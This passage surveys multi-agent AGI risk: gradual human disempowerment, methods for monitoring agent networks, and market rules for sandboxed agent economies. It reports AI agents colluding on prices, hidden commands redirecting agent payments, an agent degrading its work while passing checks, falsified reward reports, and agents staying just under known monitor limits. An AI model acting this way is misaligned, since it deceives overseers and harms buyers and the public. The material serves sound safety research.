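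### Loss of human influence

People could also lose control gradually, without any AI system seizing it. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines companies adopting software that manages their staff and negotiates their deals. The most automated companies outcompete the rest and increasingly trade with one another, too fast for regulators to follow. Their boards can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. Industry eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen people need to survive.

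Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and banks are either bypassed or automate themselves. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it continues no matter which participants carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one member wanders off. Making one company's software safe, or shutting that company down, would not be enough, because competitors would take its place. Critch therefore also wants to reduce the pressure to compete.

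The story doesn't fully explain why companies would harm their own shareholders. Part of the reason is ordinary misalignment, since training has given the software objectives that nobody understands. But something similar could happen even if the software were loyal. A board might tell its automated chief executive to stop asking for approval because rival boards have already dropped that requirement, even if every board would prefer that they all slowed down.

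How bad this gets depends on how much restraint slows a company's growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and the ruthless one grows by 20% a year while the considerate one grows by 19%. After 50 years, the ruthless company is about 1.5 times as large, a gap that taxes or regulation could probably handle. If the considerate company grows by only 10% a year, its rival ends up nearly 80 times as large. Critch's story holds only if restraint slows growth a lot or governments can't agree on rules.

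In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain why governments might not step in. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work, people lose their wages and their power to strike, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that profit can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, making it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. People might stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy is for, or they might become unable to afford land and energy.

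This argument also applies to a single system, since one general model that every employer rents could replace workers as thoroughly as a patchwork could. The number of competing organisations matters more than whether the system is single or distributed.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the companies, so they would receive the profits even if wages disappeared, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. The leaders of a few states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The reply considers it more likely that a small group would hold most of the power. It estimates that everyone losing power even though developers have solved technical alignment is about a tenth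 as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

The reply assumes that owners can make AI systems act on their behalf. But many systems would work for institutions, and a company that maximises its share price doesn't necessarily do what its shareholders want. The most plausible scenario the reply offers for everyone losing influence has about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of others that adapt and sell their models. That looks more like a patchwork than a single system, because with so many competitors no small group can agree to stop.

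In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes matters worse. People who see their influence shrinking may strike, protest or elect governments that restrict AI, which can slow or reverse the trend. This is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly. It is less reassuring about safety, because Jedlička also expects that AI could provoke serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist.

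A network with many competing owners therefore seems worse overall for human influence than a single system, if the owners can't agree on limits. A single system would face less of that competition, but most people might still lose their influence to whoever controlled it.

### A patchwork as a temporary stage

Distributed AGI may eventually give way to a single system. Shah expected AI services to come first and integrated systems to replace them later. A capable network could speed up that change by doing AI research, even if none of its agents could do the whole job alone. Hammond and colleagues consider it possible for a collective to improve itself in this way. The result might be a better network, or a single model that makes most of the network's agents unnecessary.

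One part of a network could also come to dominate the rest. Tomašev and colleagues describe how a group of agents might form a stable "intelligence core", outcompete the rest of the market and gain abilities at an accelerating rate. The group would still consist of many agents, but if they shared goals and an orchestrator, the network would lose the spread of power that was supposed to make it safer.

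To dominate, a system needs a lead that rivals can't close. The best models from OpenAI and Anthropic are now close in overall ability, so a second general system may well appear soon after the first. Each developer could then run many copies, and the world would have networks of general agents instead of a patchwork of limited ones.

If the patchwork stage is short, what its agents are used for matters more than how safe a permanent network would be. Developers might use them to test the next system for faults, or to build it before anyone has tested it properly. Rules for exchanges between agents could slow down that untested development, but they would offer much less protection against the finished system, which could do most of its work without communicating with other agents.

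## Detecting dangerous capability in a network of agents

Rules for exchanges between agents can restrict a dangerous capability only if somebody knows the network has it. Li and colleagues, who proposed the Superminds Test, observed that researchers were still evaluating AI agents individually. A network can be dangerous as a whole even if every agent in it passes its individual tests.

### Why separate tests miss combinations

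Skills, the add-on packages that extend what an agent can do, can each pass a safety check and still be dangerous together. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) applies a rule that flags anything that can both read files and send data over the internet. A skill that can do only one of these passes, but an agent with one skill of each kind could leak the files. Two agents with one skill each could do the same by talking to each other.

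*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) models how some capabilities combine to produce others, and proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. This happens when the capability requires two others and each agent has one of them. Spera concedes that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about programs. It describes a case in which agents compute a dangerous program that none of them ever requests, even as data, so a filter that looks for dangerous requests would miss it.

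These proofs show that harmful combinations are possible, but not how common they are. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 multi-tool tasks from public benchmarks included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Most such steps are harmless, like booking a flight once the price and the visa are settled. Spera's company has a provisional patent on the method. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested recent models with skills that were each harmless on their own. When an agent could combine them, attacks succeeded about a third of the time on average, and more than 90% with DeepSeek-V4.

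In *When Safe Skills Collide*, the installed skills determined what harm was possible, but the model also had to comply for that harm to happen. It complied most often, in 17 of 18 trials, in a control test with no skills installed.

Some failures also take many rounds of interaction to develop, so a question-and-answer test will generally miss them. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling all the agents in the configuration that will be deployed and letting them interact in a controlled environment. A company can do this with its own agents, but an open network has no final configuration to assemble.

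### Signs of an emerging patchwork AGI

A developer can test a single model before release and record what it could do on that date, but a network has no release date. Agents join and leave, their owners update them at different times, and the network may become capable in one field after another. For these reasons, Tomašev and colleagues write that patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival". Agents can also leave an ability unused for a long time. On Moltbook, for example, agents ignored arithmetic problems they could probably have solved.

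Tomašev and colleagues propose three signs to look for. One relies on the interaction graph, a map with a point for each agent and a line between any two that communicate.

| Sign | What an overseer would track | What could mislead the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that only coalitions solve | The hardest tasks that groups complete and no member can | A group may succeed just because it makes more attempts |
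| New abilities from new combinations | How often agents that start working together can do something new | The count rises when more agents meet, even if each meeting is no more productive |
| Stable, dense clusters | Groups in the interaction graph that keep exchanging a lot of data | An ordinary payroll system may look the same |

They would pay particular attention to a sudden jump in problem-solving ability if the agents were also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

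Clusters are the easiest sign to track, because an overseer needs to know only which agents exchange data and how much. *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring* (Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner, 2026) shows how to store such records as matrices, using simulated agents that explore a virtual environment. But the amount of traffic is a poor guide to danger, because one short message may be enough to complete a dangerous plan if it gives an agent the single fact it lacks.

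Even proposals for governing agent economies often lack this kind of monitoring. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* acknowledges that its design monitors single agents and pairs but would not detect a larger group turning into an "intelligence core".

### Comparing a group with its best member

The most direct method is to give a group and each of its members the same tasks, tools and budget, then compare their results. The comparison is easy to interpret, but showing that no member can do a task takes many attempts. If an agent fails 20 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 failures in a row. For 50 agents, that is nearly 15,000 runs for one task.

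The comparison can also give false reassurance, because a low score shows only what the group can do with its current orchestrator. And the overseer has to know which group to test and which tasks to worry about.

### Measuring whether agents complement one another

Researchers can use information theory to look for coordination without choosing dangerous tasks in advance. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tried this on groups of ten agents, all running on GPT-4.1. Each agent picked a number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the size of the group. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so they had to find different roles.

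Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the game's instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had a character with a job and a personality. In the last condition, agents had personas and were also told to think about what the others might guess.

One of Riedl's tests looks at the group as a whole. Let *V* be the group's error, the difference between its total and the target, and let *X_k* be agent *k*'s guess, measured from an equal share of the target. With *I* for mutual information, the score is

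S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Another test is whether two agents' guesses together predict what the pair will do next in a way that neither guess does alone. Riedl also measured how well three agents' guesses jointly predict the group's next error.

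| Result | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents' guesses predict the next error better than chance | no | no | yes |
| Lasting differences between agents | fewest | more | most |

The prompts changed how the agents coordinated, but the groups' success rates did not differ significantly. More synergy was associated with better results only when the agents' guesses also carried overlapping information, which Riedl interprets as a sign that they were pursuing the same goal.

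The whole-group test has a serious weakness for an overseer with only one network to judge. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed at the 5% significance level, fewer than the roughly 5% that would pass by chance if no group had synergy. Riedl's evidence comes from pooling hundreds of groups. The test can also give a negative score to a group that does have synergy, because when several agents share information, the test subtracts that information more than once.

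Synergy also doesn't show that a group is more capable than a single agent. A single agent that could guess the total directly would find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses, by halving the range each time. Riedl used the game because it makes coordination easy to measure, not to show that groups beat single agents. Before measuring synergy in a real network, an overseer would have to turn the text and code that agents exchange into numbers without losing whatever makes the exchange dangerous.

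### Testing whether a group acts as one agent

Agents can complement one another without pursuing a common goal. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for whether a group has itself become an agent. The overseer models the whole group as one rational agent with one goal, changes something about the members or their situation, and checks whether the model predicts what the group does next. The overseer needs to make these changes because many different goals can explain the group's past behaviour.

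A simple example is a learning system with two parts. A critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims only to predict accurately and the actor aims only for a high prediction, but together they behave like one agent that seeks the reward.

Jørgensen and colleagues tried the method on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might. Treating each country as a single agent, they trained a neural network to work out how its preferences would change as a result. Then they predicted pollution after 500 new changes and compared the errors with those from assuming pollution would stay the same.

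Treating countries as single agents reduced the error by 88.6% when countries decided by median vote, but increased it by 9.3% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country. The largest reduction, 95.0%, came when countries used a system of payments that gives citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. That result was almost guaranteed, because under this system a country's choice has exactly the same mathematical form as a single agent's.

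The researchers discuss applying the test to language-model agents but have not done so. An overseer would have to change the agents' goals or circumstances, which is difficult when other companies own the agents. The test also assumes that the agents have settled into stable responses to one another, but agents in a real network keep learning. And it detects unity rather than danger, so it might flag a well-run delivery company and miss a market in which agents could buy every part of a weapon design.

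Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that under certain conditions, a group cannot be a meaningful collective agent if its members' strategies never respond to changes elsewhere. More results like this might let overseers rule out some groups without testing them.

### Predicting a network from its members

Testing agents individually can be useful if the test reproduces the situation each agent will face in the network. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) did this for cascades, in which agents share a post because others have shared it. They showed one agent a post, told it how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, and asked whether it would share it. They repeated each question 200 times to estimate f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have.

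An agent gets another chance to share each time one more contact does. The probability that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k))

For example, an agent with three chances to share a post, and a 10% probability of sharing it at each, shares it 27% of the time. Baumann and Starnini used these probabilities in a standard theory of cascades and closely predicted the results of simulations with networks of 1,000 agents, including how many initial sharers a post needed to spread widely.

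The prediction worked only if the measurements took the number of contacts into account. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. On one sparse network, a post about gun rights reached about 73% of the agents after 1.6% had started sharing it. A prediction based on average responses missed this spread entirely.

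These detailed measurements required about two million queries per post to cover agents with up to 155 contacts, and the number of queries grows with the square of the largest number of contacts. The experiment used one small model, four posts and agents without memory. Agents that remember earlier exchanges would need many more measurements.

The method could help an overseer estimate whether a malicious instruction would spread through a network. It is much less useful for discovering a new capability, because the overseer has to know what to ask the agents about.

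### The number of possible coalitions

In a network of 50 agents, the number of different coalitions of five is

50! / (5! × 45!) = 2,118,760

At one dollar per test, trying every group of five agents on a single task would cost about $2.1 million, which a large company could afford. But the result may depend on the order in which the agents work, and five agents can work in 120 orders. If each agent could also have any of three prompts, there would be about 62 billion combinations, even with the same tools.

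Knowing how the agents are connected can shorten the search. *HiveMind* (2025) describes seven agents that pass information along fixed routes. Leaving out coalitions that could not work with those routes reduced the number to evaluate from 128 to 49. In an open network, agents can form new connections at any time, so an overseer can rule out far fewer coalitions.

Another option is to test a random sample of combinations. *AgentSHAP* (2025) does this for the tools of a single agent, testing about 130 of the 256 combinations of eight tools. Like *HiveMind*, it estimates Shapley values, which measure each member's average contribution across all combinations. These averages help in deciding which tools to keep, but they can hide a rare danger, because an agent that matters in only one coalition out of two million will have a value close to zero.

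How well random sampling works depends on how many specific agents a dangerous ability requires. The table shows the results if an overseer tests 10,000 random coalitions of five agents and the test always detects the ability when the necessary agents are present.

| Particular agents required | Coalitions of five that include them | Chance that the sample finds the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17,296 | almost 100% |
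| 3 | 1,081 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 46 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5% |

Sampling is therefore better for finding dangerous pairs than for finding a dangerous group of five. If all 10,000 sampled coalitions were harmless, the overseer could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.03% of all coalitions were dangerous, but that could still be about 635 coalitions. The overseer could do better by concentrating on agents that already work together, though a new orchestrator might combine agents that have never done so.

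In Spera's model, adding a capability never takes another away, so one quick calculation for all 50 agents together shows whether any coalition could reach a forbidden capability. But the calculation needs a complete list of the agents' capabilities and the ways they combine, and an overseer is most worried about the combinations nobody has thought to list.

### Thresholds, trends and false alarms

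An overseer who can't test every coalition can still watch the network for changes. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated five agents that learned by asking one another questions, some of which had answers that changed over time, like the weather. Their monitor condensed all the agents' answers into one number and raised an alarm when it left the range

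μ ± kσ

where μ is the average over a reference period, σ is the standard deviation, and *k* determines how sensitive the monitor is.

With a fixed reference period, the monitor raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. A moving period covering the last 200 rounds avoided most of these, but it could miss harmful changes that happened slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

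The trade-off seems less serious when the overseer is looking for a particular dangerous ability. If a network has learned to design a pathogen, the overseer needs to know, however normal the learning process was, so a fixed threshold makes sense. Trends are more useful for general capability, which has no obvious threshold. A network that solves 10% of a set of hard problems one month, 20% the next and 40% the month after deserves attention even if the threshold has been set at 50%. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using trends alongside thresholds, because a patchwork AGI may emerge continuously.

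Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If the measurements follow a normal distribution and *k* is 3, about 0.27% of checks on harmless groups will set off an alarm. An overseer who checks 10,000 groups a day will get about 27 false alarms. If one group is dangerous and the monitor catches it, only about one alarm in 28 will be correct. Automatic halts would then mostly stop harmless work, while investigating every alarm would take a lot of people.

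Agents may also adapt to the monitor. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hidden triggers that change over time, as in financial audits, because they expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed limit the agents know about. However, hidden triggers prevent honest operators from checking whether they are following the rules. The triggers may not stay hidden either, since agents could learn from experience which actions lead to an intervention.

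### Changing agents and divided records

Most of these methods assume that the overseer can follow the same agents over time. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copied, or deleted and restarted, and may create proxies and subagents. Suppose five agents work together for months, but their owner deletes them every evening and starts new ones with the same memories in the morning. A graph that treats each restart as a new agent will show many short-lived groups and no stable cluster. The overseer would have to track the memories, models and owners as well as the agents' names.

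Copies cause the opposite problem. If one agent becomes a thousand copies, the graph suddenly has a large, dense cluster, even though the network may have gained speed but no new skills. Methods for analysing human social networks don't have to deal with copies, and Tomašev and colleagues think the methods would need to be extended to track what each agent can do.

The records may also be split between companies. If five companies each own ten of the 50 agents, each company can test 252 coalitions of five using only its own agents. Together they can test 1,260, or about 0.06% of all possible coalitions of five. Every other coalition includes agents from at least two companies, so finding a dangerous one depends on who holds the combined data.

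### The lack of real-world tests

None of these studies has yet shown that a method for monitoring groups can find a dangerous capability in a real network. Riedl used a guessing game, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated voters, and Baumann and Starnini built artificial social networks. Helm and colleagues and Tsoukatos and colleagues also used simulations. Tomašev and colleagues did not test the three signs they propose.

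A company could run a safer version of the missing experiment on its own network. It could divide a harmless task among five of its 50 agents so that no smaller group could do it, without telling the monitoring team which five. It could then measure how often the team found the group, how long this took and how many false alarms the team raised. Investigators could also test each detection method on the records of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that cooperated in July 2026. They already know that those agents worked together, so they could check how early each method would have detected the cooperation.

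## Sandboxed agent economies and their market rules

An overseer who can't reliably detect a dangerous group of agents can still try to make such groups less likely to form by setting the rules under which agents trade. Several of the researchers behind the patchwork hypothesis had worked on this idea earlier. In September 2025, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues) described a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another.

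### How separate an agent economy can be

Sandbox economies differ in how they arise and how separate they are from the human economy. They can be intentional, meaning someone designed them, or emergent, meaning they grew unplanned as people adopted agents. They are permeable if money, data and actions pass freely to and from the outside world, and impermeable otherwise.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
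|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents buy and sell on ordinary websites with ordinary money | Agents trade mostly with one another because they have trouble paying or billing people |
| Intentional | A city lets agents run its delivery vehicles under supervision | Researchers run a simulated market with invented customers |

Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless somebody intervenes. The agents would then be taking part in the human economy, so "sandbox" would be little more than a name. Permeability is also hard to control because it depends on many people's decisions. If one bank refuses payments from agents, for example, their owners can go to another.

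The researchers' main worry about permeability is that a collapse among agents could spread to ordinary businesses. It could resemble the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs are thought to have reacted to one another so quickly that share prices collapsed before people could respond.

One way to limit contagion is to give agents their own currency, which people can exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If exchanges were capped at $1 million a day, for example, panicking agents could pull out no more than that before regulators had time to act. But a firm that kept its budget in the agents' currency would still lose money. The currency also wouldn't stop an agent from sending a harmful email.

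### Equal budgets and shared missions

Early studies suggest that more capable AI agents negotiate better deals for their users, so people who can afford better agents could widen their advantage. Tomašev and colleagues propose countering this with an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user gets the same amount of agent currency, which their agents use to bid for shared resources such as computing time, datasets or priority for urgent tasks.

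Suppose Ana and Ben each start with 100 credits. Ana's agent buys a night of computing time for 60, and Ben's agent buys access to a dataset for 30. That leaves Ana with the computing time and 40 credits, and Ben with access to the dataset and 70 credits. The result passes Dworkin's "envy test" if neither would rather have what the other has.

Giving each person's agent the same auction budget doesn't make the agents equally good at bidding, so people with more capable agents may still do better. People without agents get nothing unless somebody represents them. If each person gets 100 credits, someone who can register as ten people gets 1,000, so the auction needs a way to verify that each account belongs to a different person.

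The other proposal is a mission economy, which pays agents for progress towards a goal that society has chosen, such as cutting pollution. The idea comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on public policy. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that mission-based policies have not yet succeeded in many of the areas where people have proposed them. Critics say that such policies rely too much on central government, favour chosen industries and have side effects, as when an environmental mission slows growth in poor countries. Agents might also find ways to collect the reward without doing the work, such as falsifying emissions reports when a mission pays for reported cuts.

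### Four layers of protection and the problem of leaks

The December 2025 paper on patchwork AGI extends the idea of a designed sandbox into a four-layer safety proposal. Market design sets the rules and incentives. Baseline agent safety sets standards each agent must meet before entering the market. Monitoring and oversight are used to find problems the rules don't prevent. Regulatory mechanisms, such as liability and insurance, add outside authority.

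Tomašev and colleagues start their market design with insulation. They want to keep agents off the open internet and away from real financial systems and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside data through approved gateways, and people would check consequential outputs, such as payments or messages, before they took effect. Inside the sandbox, each agent would register a role, such as data analyst, and could use only the tools and data that the role requires. Filters would remove malicious instructions planted in web pages or databases.

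An agent economy is valuable only because it affects the world, but every channel that lets it do so could also let harm through. If agents in a sandbox can't send payments, they can't steal money, but they can't pay suppliers either. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They prefer a permeable sandbox with monitored channels to complete isolation, and suggest starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

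Human checks are hard to scale. If the agents take a million outward actions a day and a reviewer can check one a minute for eight hours, checking everything would take about 2,080 reviewers. If an automatic filter referred only 1% of actions to people, 21 reviewers would be enough, but safety would then depend mainly on the filter. A capable group of agents might also flood the reviewers with requests or manipulate them.

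### How agents behave as buyers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Microsoft researchers, tested agents in a fully isolated market. In the larger version, 100 agents acted for invented customers and 300 for invented businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for businesses, asked them questions, received offers and paid.

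A customer who got everything they asked for received a value of twice the items' average price. Otherwise, the value was zero. For example, a customer who wanted outdoor seating and a dish with an average price of $10 gained $11 by paying $9 for both, but lost $9 if the restaurant had no outdoor seating.

Agents using GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when they were given a list of the three best matches. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading models still did better than simply choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

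The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues reported that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, but only a 4.5-fold advantage when GPT-4.1 chose contractors.

In such a market, a restaurant gains more from replying faster than from improving its food. An agent that pauses to run a safety check before making an offer will lose business to one that doesn't. The market could remove the advantage of replying first by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. The models in the study are more than a year old, and the agents couldn't learn from earlier purchases, so newer agents may compare offers more carefully.

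### Collusion between pricing agents

Sellers collude when they keep prices above the level competition would produce. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing programs trained by trial and error can learn to do this without communicating. Those programs needed long, costly training, which made it doubtful that firms would use them.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

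The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two versions of the instructions. One version repeated the importance of profit, and the other pointed out that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. A regulator who read either version would find nothing wrong with it. Prices rose above the competitive level with both, but they were higher with the version that stressed profit, and the two sellers' combined profits in that case came close to what a monopolist would earn.

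The agents' notes suggested that they were trying to avoid a price war. To test whether this aim affected their behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

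Collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports ten runs for each market size, using a fairly small DeepSeek model. Two sellers took an average of 195 rounds to reach lasting collusion, three took 208 and four took 542. Five sellers did not reach it within 1,000 rounds. Keeping many competitors in a market is therefore a simple protection, though 1,000 rounds may take agents only a few hours.

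Agents may also collude openly if they can send messages. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its coordination had worked.

### Charges for harm and for activity

The proposed market rules are meant to make such behaviour unprofitable or limit the damage. One rule would charge agents that harm others. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a shared database that agents search. An agent that fills it with repetitive summaries makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. The market could charge a fee for each new entry, based on how closely it resembles existing verified entries. The fee would be high for an entry that was 95% redundant and low for a new, verifiable fact.

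The fee fails when similarity is a poor measure of usefulness. A second laboratory that confirms an experimental result adds valuable information, but its report will look redundant. An agent can also reword an old summary until it looks new. Tomašev and colleagues accept that repetition is sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own way to estimate the value of information.

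A transaction tax applies to every exchange, harmful or not. It is meant to discourage behaviour that is profitable only because messages cost almost nothing, such as sending endless offers or probing other agents for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that sends a million probes pays $1,000, while one that needs 50 messages to arrange a purchase pays five cents.

This tax won't stop an attacker who expects to steal much more than $1,000. It also gives firms a reason to replace several communicating agents with one that does the whole job internally. Overseers would then have fewer messages to read, and being able to read agents' messages is one of the main safety advantages of a network.

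Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated several of these rules in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*. They measured toxicity (the average estimated probability that a completed deal was harmful) and welfare (the total benefit to the agents). Raising the tax from zero to 30% cut welfare by 47%, while toxicity rose from 29.4% to 31.3%. When they made agents pay for the harm they were expected to cause, welfare fell from 262 to −68 and toxicity didn't change.

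These results provide little evidence about whether charges work, because most of the simulated agents followed fixed scripts and could only pay the charges, not change their behaviour. In a separate simulation, toxicity was 34% lower when the standard for accepting deals could adapt than when it was fixed.

Aiersilan and Savitt also report that strict rules reduced welfare by 40% without making the market safer. But the market with strict rules had two additional badly behaved agents, and harmful deals did more damage there, so the 40% loss can't be attributed to the rules alone.

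### Certificates and reputation

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may have to charge more. Suppose a job costs an agent $10 and the checks add $2. If buyers can't tell which agents run the checks, they will choose the cheaper ones, and the careful agents must drop their checks or leave the market. Tomašev and colleagues propose safety certificates so that careful agents can charge a higher price.

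This works if buyers care about the harm the checks prevent. A buyer may pay 2 more to protect their own bank account, but they have much less reason to pay to protect strangers' medical records. To prevent harm to outsiders, the market would have to require the certificate or charge uncertified agents more than the 2 they save.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes that auditors test how well an agent withstands attacks and other difficult conditions, and that its weakest result limit the size of the deals it can make. Agents would then have a reason to become more robust even if their customers didn't care. Baxi proves that becoming more robust is the most profitable strategy in the model, but in practice the scheme also depends on whether the audits predict how agents behave in the market.

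Buyers also have to recognise false certificates. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses put invented awards, fake reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent more money to the dishonest businesses, and hidden commands often redirected all of these models' payments. Agents therefore need to be able to verify a certificate with its issuer, and they must do so.

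An agent's reputation is based on what it has done, rather than how it performed in an audit. Agents with good records would get access to more important work, and the market would quickly block those that betrayed their partners' trust. But an agent can build up a good record on small jobs and then use it to commit one large fraud. Its owner can also replace the agent's model while keeping the record. And unless the market ties every agent to a verified owner, an owner can abandon a bad record and register a new agent.

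An agent can also get worse without losing its good record. In one of Aiersilan and Savitt's simulations, an agent gradually cut its costs by 98% and lowered the quality of its work, but still passed every pass-or-fail test. Measures that tracked gradual changes in quality detected the decline.

### Bonds and AI judges

Another proposed rule requires an agent to deposit a bond before it takes on a task with serious consequences. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the victim or an insurance pool.

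The size of the bond depends on the odds of getting caught. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give the condition for a penalty to deter misconduct. If *p* is the chance that the overseer detects misconduct, *S* is the penalty and *G* is the gain from misconduct, then the expected penalty must at least equal the gain:

p × S ≥ G

Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating, and the overseer catches 20% of cheats. With a bond of 500, the expected loss is 0.2 × 500 = 100, the same as the gain, so the bond must exceed 500 to deter cheating. This assumes that an agent that gets caught keeps the 100. If the market could also recover the gain, any bond above 400 would be enough.

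The overseer will also make mistakes. If it wrongly penalises honest agents in 1% of tasks, a bond of 500 costs them an average of 0.01 × 500 = 5 per task.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Bond must exceed | Average cost to an honest agent per task |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 |
| 20% | 500 | 5 |
| 50% | 200 | 2 |
| 90% | 111 | 1.1 |

Better detection therefore helps honest agents as well as deterring cheats. Fewer wrongful penalties would also help honest agents. With a bond of 500, an appeals process that cut wrongful penalties from 1% to 0.1% of tasks would reduce their average cost from 5 to 0.5 per task.

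Bonds are much harder on small businesses than on large ones, even though the average cost per task is the same. That cost is 5, a quarter of the profit on a task that earns 20 before penalties. A large operator with 10,000 tasks can expect about 100 wrongful penalties and plan for them. A newcomer with 500 can take on just one task at a time, and a single mistake by the overseer puts it out of business. It has an 18% chance of failing this way within its first 20 tasks. Running 50 tasks at once would require 25,000 in deposits.

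Bonds could therefore concentrate the market in a few large firms, which Tomašev and colleagues also want to avoid. Smaller bonds for smaller tasks would help, as long as there is less to gain by cheating on those tasks. Newcomers could also buy insurance, but an insurer may charge them more because they have no track record.

A bond large enough to deter cheating may not cover the harm. If an agent earned 100 by selling personal records and their release caused a million in damage, a bond of 500 would hardly compensate the victims. A bond also won't deter an agent willing to lose money to achieve some other goal.

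For ordinary disputes about the quality of work, the proposal relies on smart contracts, programs that automatically release payment when the work meets agreed conditions. Such a contract can check that a translation arrived on time and that the translator used no forbidden data. It can't assess the translation's quality, so an AI judge would read the work and the contract, then pass or fail the work.

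A judge that wrongly fails good work costs honest agents money, and one that passes bad work lets careless agents keep their payment. Agents might try to manipulate the judge with text hidden in their work, and a judge built on the same base model as the agent may miss the errors the agent missed. Tomašev and colleagues want independent organisations to supply the judges and test them strictly. For large payments, the parties could also use two judges built on different models and send disagreements to a person.

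### Circuit breakers and limits on growth

Charges and penalties work too slowly to stop a sudden crisis, so the proposed agent markets would also have circuit breakers that act immediately, like those stock exchanges use to pause trading when prices fall sharply. The triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The first response would be higher fees or a limit on how often certain agents can act. In the most serious cases, all non-essential activity would stop until overseers had identified the problem.

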